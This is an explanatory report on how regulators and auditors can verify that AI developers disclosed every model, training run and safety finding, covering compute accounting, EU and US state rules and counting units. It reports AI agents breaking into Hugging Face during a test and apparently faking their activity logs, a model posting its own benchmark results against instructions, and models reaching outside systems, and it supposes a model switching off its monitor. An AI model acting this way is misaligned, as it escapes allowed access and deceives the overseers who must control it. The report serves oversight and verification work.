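# How to check that an AI developer has left no model, training run or safety finding undisclosed

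## Why it is hard to show that nothing was left out

Companies that train the most capable AI models make declarations to regulators, auditors and the public. A declaration is a formal statement, public or confidential, about a developer's models, training runs, safety findings or use of computing power. A verifier is anyone outside the company who checks a declaration, such as a regulator, an auditor, another country or a researcher. Many declarations are voluntary, but the law now requires some. According to *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, three American states had passed AI safety laws, but only California's, SB 53, was in force. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of the models they use in-house. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and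 Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a developer lists four models, with the computing power that went into each and the results of its safety tests. A verifier who doubts one entry can ask for that model, rerun the tests and compare the results. But if the developer trained a fifth model and left it off the list, the verifier has no entry to check. All four entries could pass every check and the declaration would still be incomplete.

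Nuclear inspectors have learned how hard it is to show that nothing was left out. For two decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked declared material at declared sites, until it uncovered a hidden programme in Iraq in 1991. It now also aims to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in a country. The agency reports its findings on declared material and on completeness separately, and completeness is harder to establish. Of the 137 states that gave it the fuller form of access in 2024, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others it could confirm this only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything else.

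An omission is easier to spot when someone has already named the missing item. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on "loss of control" dangers. The group did not need access to OpenAI's computers, because it could compare the company's commitments with what it had published. A verifier has no such commitment to check when nobody outside the company has heard of the model.

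### What may be missing

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training run is one continuous or resumed process of adjusting those weights on data. During a run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and anyone who holds a checkpoint can run it as a model. Post-training is further training after the main run, for instance on sample conversations or on tasks with a reward, and it turns a raw model into one that people can use. A single main run can yield many post-trained variants.

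Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, for example 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which some duty applies to a model. The first possible omission from a declaration is therefore a model above the threshold.

The developer's list may also omit a training run. A run can matter even if the developer abandoned it or only used it to extend a model already on the list. Outsiders often learn about runs late and by accident. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) took this from the company's IPO filing.

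Safety findings are harder to pin down than models or training runs. The term covers any test result, observation or incident that bears on whether a model is dangerous, and a finding may exist only as a log file or a message between colleagues. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how developers should report their tests, asks them to state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model and did not report it. It names the "file-drawer" risk, an old worry in science that unwelcome results go unpublished. Delay can do some of the same damage. Transformer found that OpenAI apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had disobeyed instructions by posting its own benchmark results on the public internet, and that in the meantime the company had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning the incident.

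A developer can also list every model and still leave a version unreviewed. For example, it might test only a model's final version while staff work every day with an earlier or differently post-trained checkpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the auditor's version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". Developers keep many checkpoints, research models, partner previews and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an audit can correctly find the flagship well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

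Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Some of these models have fewer safeguards than released ones, because researchers often need versions without guardrails for their tests. Some are also more powerful. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control systems more powerful than those they offered to the public.

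Whether an unreviewed checkpoint breaks any rule depends largely on the developer's safety framework. This is the company's own document describing which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a test reveals one. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no standard for how good that description must be.

### Not covered, lost or hidden

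The same blank in a declaration can have three causes, and the verifier needs a different test for each.

Sometimes the disclosure rule never covered the missing item. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company disclosed it, but a commentator quoted in Transformer said that none of the three state laws seemed to require it to report the incident. In such a case, searching the developer's premises won't reveal a breach, because there is none. It is more useful to compare the rule with what the company does, look closely at anything that falls just outside the rule's definitions, and improve the rule if needed.

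Developers sometimes leave things out because they don't know about them. In the registration statement for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during misconfigured tests that began in April. Anthropic found out in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to reread its own transcripts. A declaration of safety findings written in June would therefore have been incomplete even if everyone involved had been honest.

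A verifier can look for accidental omissions by comparing records that the developer made for different purposes, such as the internal bill for chip time and the register of models. A forgotten run will probably appear in one but not the other. Random sampling also works well, because nobody chose which records to leave out and staff have little reason to obstruct the search.

Those methods are much less effective if the developer hid the item. Whoever keeps a run off the register can also relabel the bill for it, so agreement between two company records is weak evidence. The verifier then needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as a supplier's delivery notes, readings from a power meter that someone else installed, or an account from an employee willing to talk. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, a stated degree of confidence tied to the access and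 tests behind it. The two lower levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, they judged that the two higher levels, which aim to detect deception, were not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that cannot account for all its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors. A verifier will rarely know at first which is true. It makes sense to ask for an explanation before alleging concealment, and to check that explanation against a source the company did not write.

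### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's task into two parts. It assumes that organisations declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. One part of the task is to check that the declared training and deployment happened as described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other is to show that nothing was left out, which means showing that the use of known data centres is fully accounted for and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. If all of these claims are true, then no large-scale use of AI chips broke the rules.

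The scheme tracks chips because they are comparatively easy to count, whereas electricity has many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up very little space. But "large-scale" in the paper means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and smaller jobs can fall within the margin of error. A test that produces a dangerous result may need only a handful of chips for an afternoon. Compute accounting, which matches declared workloads against the chips' total capacity, can therefore help reveal undisclosed models and training runs, but will do little to reveal an undisclosed safety finding.

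Baker and colleagues warn that a developer set on cheating will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. If an undeclared run had a 95% chance of discovery in a known data centre and a 30% chance at a hidden site (both figures are made up), the developer would pick the hidden site. The overall chance of discovery would then be roughly 30%, however good the meters are in the known buildings. They note an exception, which is that a developer could split a violation across several places, with each piece too small to count on its own. To allow for this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the search limit in each place at half of the overall threshold.

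The paper was written for agreements between states, where a government may put its full resources into concealment, although it allows that the inspected party could be a private institution. A company under domestic law does not run the courts, the power grid or the customs service. Where the law grants the power, a regulator can demand records from the company's chip supplier, landlord and electricity provider, and can punish a false statement. Those conditions make a secret data centre harder to keep, and the company is probably more likely to leave out chips that it rents from someone else, perhaps abroad.

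The regulator's task is also narrower, because it has to show only that this company uses no undeclared site. Checking every data centre would be much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that size hospitals, hotels and cold stores put a similar load on the grid.

Other changes make the verifier's job harder. The RAND paper lists national intelligence agencies as a source of evidence, but an ordinary auditor has nothing comparable. Existing domestic powers can also be very weak. In California, companies send reports on internal use to a state office where, according to Transformer, a single adviser reviews them and cannot compel the company to do anything.

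### An invented developer

The worked examples all use one fictional developer. It has 500,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. In practice, the chips achieve 40% of that peak, a share known as utilisation. The developer stores 400 checkpoints and is subject to a legal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

Together, the chips of the invented developer deliver

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 operations per second.

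At that rate, the full fleet reaches the reporting threshold in 5 × 10^5 seconds, or just under six days. Over a year it performs about 6.3 × 10^27 operations, so a run at the threshold uses about 1.6% of the annual total. The hypothetical developer could also spread the run over a year by using 8,000 of its chips while the other 492,000 did their declared work. A verifier whose estimate of total use may be off by 2% could find that the declared use matches the estimate and still miss the run. The checkpoints pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since one unreviewed copy in use is one file among 400.

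### What a verifier can hope for

Inspectors cannot prove that nothing is missing. The IAEA, which has carried out inspections for more than half a century, writes in its safeguards glossary that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance", and aims for credible assurance instead. For planning, it can set a required detection probability, which is the chance that a given search would detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material (8 kilograms for plutonium) within a set period, if the diversion had happened.

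Work on AI has begun to produce similar figures. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that identifies at least 96% of training runs from electricity readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The test used simulated data and assumed that the operator was not trying to hide the training. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence in an overall verdict.

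For the invented developer, a good result might be that if the company had carried out an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations or more in the past twelve months, this search would have had a 90% chance of finding it. The probability that no such run took place depends on both that figure and how much reason there was to suspect one beforehand.

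## Deciding what counts as one model, one training run and one finding

A verifier who claims a 90% chance of finding an undeclared training run must first agree with the developer on where one run ends and the next begins, and on what counts as one model. The reportable unit is whatever a disclosure rule counts as one model, one training run or one finding. If the rule defines this unit vaguely, a developer can answer almost any charge of omission by saying the missing item was part of something already on the list.

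AI development leaves a lot of room for that reply. The main run, called pre-training, can produce hundreds of checkpoints. Post-training may then include fine-tuning, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which uses tasks with a reward. The company may also keep a variant without safeguards for its researchers. In distillation, the developer trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing one's outputs. Some products also use a router to send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, although the customer sees a single name. Honest people could disagree about whether all of this counts as one model or several hundred.

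### The European Union's broad definition

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that develop such models and put them on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. The Commission says that distillation, compression and the merging of weights make it hard to say where one model ends, so it chose a broad definition.

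Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. A provider could therefore fine-tune and re-release a model for years without creating a second one. Throughout that time, it must keep the documentation current and, for the most powerful models, keep assessing the risks. But if the provider leaves a new version off its list, the verifier can't claim that a model is missing, only that the existing model's documents are out of date.

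The Commission applies a different rule to other companies that alter the model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its alteration uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is relative because the same alteration takes more compute on a larger model.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of one of two fixed thresholds, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. A model above 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as model evaluations and incident reports.

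The law firm Orrick points out in its summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), that the original provider never has to apply the one-third rule to its own work. It could use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training and still have one model, while an outside company that did the same work would have its own model to document.

A bigger gap is in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company that trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own AI research may have nothing to declare. The Commission narrows the gap somewhat by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. People could easily disagree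 about what "essential" means when, for example, an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a released one.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission does not seem to have revised them in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion, and the Commission's publication page is dated 18 July 2025.

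### Which compute belongs in the total

A threshold also needs a rule about which operations to add up. Under the annex to the guidelines, providers of models that may pose systemic risk should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including every stage that changed the weights. If the provider merged several sets of weights, it adds the compute used to produce each set.

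Providers must count the compute they used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

Providers may leave out the compute they used for evaluations, for research that only taught their staff something, for auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and for training the parent model in distillation. A small model can therefore have a modest compute total even if it learned mostly from a parent that took ten times as much compute to train. If the parent generated private training examples for the small model, the provider counts the compute used to generate them but not the compute used to train the parent.

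These exclusions are reasonable for judging a single model, but they make verification harder because the excluded operations still ran on the developer's chips. The compute declared for all models will therefore always add up to less than the data centres' total. Unless the developer declares the excluded compute separately, an undeclared training run could be hidden in the difference.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers can base them on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, or on the structure of the model. For many large language models, the second method gives about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). A verifier could ask for both estimates, because a large gap between them might mean that one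 leaves out a stage of training.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), these are models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

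The definitions and thresholds in Illinois closely follow those of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text before final passage) requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

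The definitions in the Illinois text do not cover "substantially modified", but a large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. If the framework contains a measurable test, such as a rise of a set number of points on a named evaluation, a verifier can apply that test to the developer's releases and find any that lack a report. If the framework only promises case-by-case judgement, the verifier will find it very hard to prove that a report is missing.

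The Illinois text narrows the duty further by defining "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for research, development or evaluation. A model that never leaves the company needs no public report, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of any internal risk assessments, as in California.

European and American rules can classify the same work differently. Suppose a company takes someone else's model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training. The addition is 22% of the original compute, too little to make the company a provider under the EU rules. Under the Illinois wording, the company seems to have made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

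A compute threshold will also miss dangerous models that needed less compute. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Ways to stay below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could build capable models that no threshold covers. It deals partly with Executive Order 14110, a since-revoked US order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then improved it with a large amount of fine-tuning.

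One proposal is to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one go or in instalments. Those who proposed this rejected counting all fine-tuning because most of it takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Hugging Face also already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. They also thought it undesirable to count training that aligns a model with human preferences.

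The 15% comes from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's test error to its training compute. In the version they used, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They took a 2% fall in error, about twice the normal variation, as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. To get it, a developer has to multiply its training compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

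which is an increase of 14.4%.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much as the same amount of extra pre-training would. But Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Removing a model's safeguards would probably also take far less than 15%. Their rule is useful for catching disguised retraining, but a verifier shouldn't rely on it to identify every change that matters for safety.

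One proposal is that regulators consider a compute saving of up to about ten times for distillation and other kinds of reuse. Reported savings vary a lot. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, but another project distilled a model with 50 times less compute. Developers can also enlarge a trained network and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76%, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. A verifier can check how many operations a run used, but the right multiplier for a new method is a matter of opinion.

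### Where one training run ends

Developers often start the same training several times and keep the best result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) describes a checkpoint as one sample from a "recipe", the data, software and settings that determine a run apart from chance. The researchers surveyed the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Only three reported results from more than one run, and two stated that the released model was the best of three. They propose a "recipe card" that reports how many runs the developer made, including those it discarded.

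Choi and colleagues mainly want users to know how often training fails, but discarded runs can also affect a compute total. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then applies three rounds of reinforcement learning in a row, each using 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. If it instead starts three separate runs from the same checkpoint, keeps the best and deletes the others, it uses just as much compute, but the surviving model's total is only 9 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. If it averages the weights from all three runs, the total under the Commission's annex would again be 1.1 × 10^26.

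A list of training runs should give each branch its own entry, recording the checkpoint it started from, the compute it used and what became of it. A run that stops because of a hardware fault and resumes with the same settings does not need a new entry. Under this rule, the developer can still discard failed branches but has to include them in the count.

### Choosing a unit for models

The pre-training run is the easiest unit to declare, because there are few large ones, each needs a lot of hardware, and many people in the company will know about them. But declaring only pre-training runs leaves out whatever the developer adds later, including long reinforcement learning runs and variants with fewer safeguards. A company that keeps building on one old base model may go years without declaring a new run.

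A model family is a group of related models under one name, often in several sizes. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, note that these models often share a development process and release documents, so a single declaration for the family saves repetition. The family can include distilled models, which a count of pre-training runs may miss. However, the developer decides which models belong to the family, and a single declaration may hide that only one of them went through safety testing.

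Counting checkpoints removes most of that discretion, since a stored set of weights either exists or does not. The count includes forgotten intermediate versions as well as unsafe variants. But the list would be very long, and reviewing every item would be wasteful because neighbouring checkpoints differ so little. Even a perfect list of weights would not show how people use them. The same file may be used to answer customers' questions behind strict filters and also be run inside the company with access to its code.

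To capture those differences, a rule could count deployments, meaning each combination of models, tools and permissions that a group of people can use. A product with a router would count as one deployment containing several models. This unit comes closest to what people are exposed to, but it leaves out models in storage, which someone could steal or start using tomorrow. Products also change often, so the developer would have to keep updating the list. The rule would also have to specify whether internal deployment counts.

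A jump in capabilities works better as a trigger for a fresh safety review of a listed model than as the test for counting a new one. The Commission's one-third rule is a stand-in for that test, because it is meant to pick out modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators care most about such changes, including those that took little compute. But a verifier cannot tell whether an unlisted model made a jump without first finding and testing it. Developers could also avoid having to count a new model by choosing easy tests.

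### Counting an invented family of models

Suppose the invented developer pre-trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then applies 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It distils a smaller model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses a negligible amount of compute to make one variant of the finished large model without safeguards. It keeps 40 checkpoints of the large model. Thirty are from pre-training and ten are from equal intervals during reinforcement learning, the last of which is the finished model. The company sells the distilled model, uses the large one for its own programming and gives the variant to its safety researchers.

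| Rule | Reportable units | What they are |
|---|---:|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP in pre-training alone | 0 | Pre-training used 8 × 10^25 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP in total, as in the state laws | 1 or 2 | The finished model, and the variant if it counts as separate |
| The Commission's lifecycle | 1 or 2 | The whole family, or the distilled model separately |
| Remedies of Pistillo and Villalobos | 1 or 2 | The finished model, and the distilled model if its multiplier exceeds 5 |
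| Every stored set of weights | 42 | 40 checkpoints, the variant and the distilled model |
| Every stored set with more than 10^26 FLOP behind it | 5 | The last four checkpoints and the variant |
| Every deployment, internal ones included | 3 | One for each of the three groups of users |
| Every capability jump | Unknown | Depends on the choice and results of tests |

Whether the state laws apply to this family depends on the cumulative total. Pre-training alone stays below 10^26, and the model passes that threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. A verifier who collected records only for pre-training runs would find nothing above the threshold. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, the vetoed California bill SB 1047 would not have covered the model either, because fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

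When a total is this close to the threshold, the precision of the estimate matters. If a state accepted the Commission's 30% margin, the developer could report 8.5 × 10^25 for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^26. The report would be within the margin, and the model would appear to need no declaration. Developers should therefore declare anything that might exceed the threshold once they allow for the error.

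The rows for the state laws and the Commission show which models the definitions cover, but publication duties also depend on release. The company sells only the distilled model, which on a plain reading is below the state threshold. Under the Illinois text, the company would not have to publish a report on any of its models, although it would send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from using the large model in-house.

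The distilled model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and is on the EU market, assuming the company sells it there. It is less clear whether the parent counts as part of the same model. If distillation is later development of the parent, the two are one model with one set of duties. If the distilled model started its own lifecycle, the company could argue that the parent was only ever a research tool. The guidelines mention distillation as a reason for the broad definition, which favours treating the two as one model but does not settle the question.

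### Recording a model's ancestors

Much of this uncertainty would matter less if every model came with a record of what it was made from. Hong and colleagues propose such a record, called a model map. Its points are models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and online AI services, and its links show how one contributed to another. The 13 kinds of link cover distillation, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and routing, which they group with other cases where a model relies on another while it runs.

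Researchers built maps by hand for 15 model families from published technical reports and recorded 2,778 separate links, some up to nine steps away from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, an unusually open family of models, contains 681 items, including 163 models, while the map for OpenAI's GPT-4 contains 38 items. OpenAI disclosed much less, so the smaller count doesn't show that GPT-4 was simpler to make.

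These maps showed connections that the developers had not intended. Anthropic found that Claude 4 was repeating false statements from Claude 3, because web pages the company collected for training contained text generated by the older model. The OLMo 3 team avoided using Llama models directly because of their licence, but Llama had rewritten some of the training material several steps earlier.

Each record points to others, which is the most useful feature for a verifier. If the map of a declared model names a parent that is missing from the developer's list of models, the verifier has found an omission without inspecting any servers. Unnamed parents are also useful leads. All but one of the 15 maps contained links from unnamed sources, and the share of such links was generally higher for models whose developers keep the weights private.

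Hong and colleagues did not design their maps to be exhaustive. The maps stop at websites, online services and other foundation models, and each traces a model's ancestors but not its descendants. An abandoned model with no descendants would therefore not appear in any other model's ancestry. Developers have the most information about their own models, so a regulator could ask them to map them all, but it would still need a list of training runs to find the abandoned ones.

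### What counts as one finding

The same difficulty arises with safety findings, where the boundaries are less clear. Suppose the invented developer tests whether its model will switch off the software that monitors it. Staff run the test 200 times on each of five successive checkpoints, and the model switches off the monitor 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 times. Under the company's rule, a checkpoint fails if this happens in at least 5% of runs, or ten of the 200.

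If a finding is a failed test, there are none, because even the last checkpoint passed with 4.5%. If a finding is a single bad result, there are 20. Someone who compares the tests would report one finding, that the behaviour has become nine times as common. If only incidents count, there are no findings until the model switches off a monitor during real work.

Incident rules have the advantage of applying to something that happened, but their definitions vary widely. In the Illinois text, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights or a model copying itself out, without that condition. The Illinois definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed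 to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk increased, and if it decides that the risk did not materially increase, a verifier who looks only at filed incidents will not learn about the case.

Patterns are often the most informative findings, but they make poor units for counting because nobody can list all the patterns analysts might have noticed. It is better to count each planned test on each model version as one unit, and to record all attempts and results, including passes. A reader with the complete results can look for patterns without relying on the developer to have reported them. Unexpected behaviour outside tests needs its own log, where staff enter the event first and decide later how serious it was. The log will fill up with trivial entries that someone has to sort, but it will be much harder for the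 developer to argue that an event never qualified for it.

### Units that make an omission provable

A good unit for counting starts with an event that leaves a trace, such as starting a training job, saving a set of weights, giving someone access or scheduling a test. Two people with the same records should get the same count. "Substantial modification" can still be the test for which models need a new risk report, but it is a poor test for which models to list.

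If software numbers every run and test when it starts, before anyone knows the result, deleting a failure leaves a gap in the sequence. A developer that numbers only the results it plans to keep can leave out half its work without creating a gap.

Each entry should name its parents and give only the compute it added. In the invented case, the three amounts are 8 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which add up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about seven and a half days for the whole fleet. The verifier can compare this total with the chip records. If the entry for the distilled model also included its parent's compute, the total would be too high, and the excess could hide an undeclared run.

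The developer could keep a list of all 42 sets of weights, which software can update with little effort, and write full safety reports only on the three deployments. The rules should define in advance what may stay off the list, such as exact copies and the output of debugging jobs below a stated size. If the verifier finds a 43rd set of weights on a server and no exception applies, the developer can't claim that another entry covered it.

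## What developers must declare, and how to make a declaration testable

A verifier can use a numbered list of weights and training runs only if the developer has to hand it over, which neither the EU nor California requires. Their laws require notices and reports about particular events, such as a model crossing a compute threshold, a release or a serious accident. A developer can train a model and use it for months before any of these events occurs.

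### The duties in December 2026

The earliest filing the EU requires is a notice to the European Commission about a model's training compute. A provider must send it within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of it becoming known that the model will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models and should be exempt from the systemic-risk duties. If the Commission agrees, those duties end when it informs the provider.

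The words "or when it becomes known" matter because training can be very fast. The invented developer's full fleet performs 10^25 operations in about 14 hours and 2.4 × 10^26 in two weeks. If the notice period began only when a run reached the threshold, the notice could arrive after the developer had finished the model. Runs of that size are planned in advance, so a verifier can compare the date of the notice with the date a manager approved the run or reserved the chips.

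California's SB 53 defines two classes of company, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

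Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The basic contents are modest: a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also summarise their safety assessments and publish a safety framework, which they must review every year. They must publish any "material modification" to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but the law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025). The statute, whose text Counsel Stack publishes, also sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

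| Who files | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a general-purpose model | Model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or will | Two weeks | European Commission | No | EU fine |
| EU: provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | EU fine |
| California: frontier developer | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | By the release | Own website | Yes | $1 million, large developers only |
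| California: large frontier developer | Safety framework, and material changes to it | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Own website | Yes | $1 million |
| California: large frontier developer | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million |
| California: frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million, large developers only |
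| California: frontier developer | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No | $1 million, large developers only |

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class.

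The EU also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. An older model's absence from the Commission's files is therefore not necessarily a breach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits from 2028. These audits will be the first duty under the three state laws to have someone other than the developer examine the records. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that leaves something out faces no legal penalty under it.

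### What the duties leave out

An unreleased model does not need a California transparency report, and the only regular record of it is the confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use".

A duty to summarise risk assessments requires nothing of a company that does none. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments, or for doing them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. The safety framework does not solve this problem because, as an analysis for the California State Assembly noted, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

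A large developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statutory text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A verifier who finds no summary for the spring can start by asking for that letter.

Alarming behaviour that hurts nobody can also go unreported. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers deception of the developer, subject to the conditions about tests and catastrophic risk described earlier.

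Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although it was unclear from the public accounts in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena expected the condition about catastrophic risk to be the hardest to satisfy, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

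State officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, outside investigators published evidence that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The evidence makes deception much easier to argue, but it came after the state had given its answer, and it came out because OpenAI chose to give the investigators access.

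Arnold and Llerena object that a company must first decide whether there was deception and whether the risk rose, and only then has to provide the information others would need to judge. Even a mandatory report can be very short. The statute requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

According to CNA, American law places no general duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. These rules probably would not cover a model that tries to disable its monitor in a test.

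The size limits in California's SB 53 leave other developers with few duties or none. A well-funded laboratory that trains a model with 10^27 operations but has no products, and so no revenue, does not have to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large developers. A company with billions in revenue whose biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under the law.

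### Does the EU Act reach models used only in-house?

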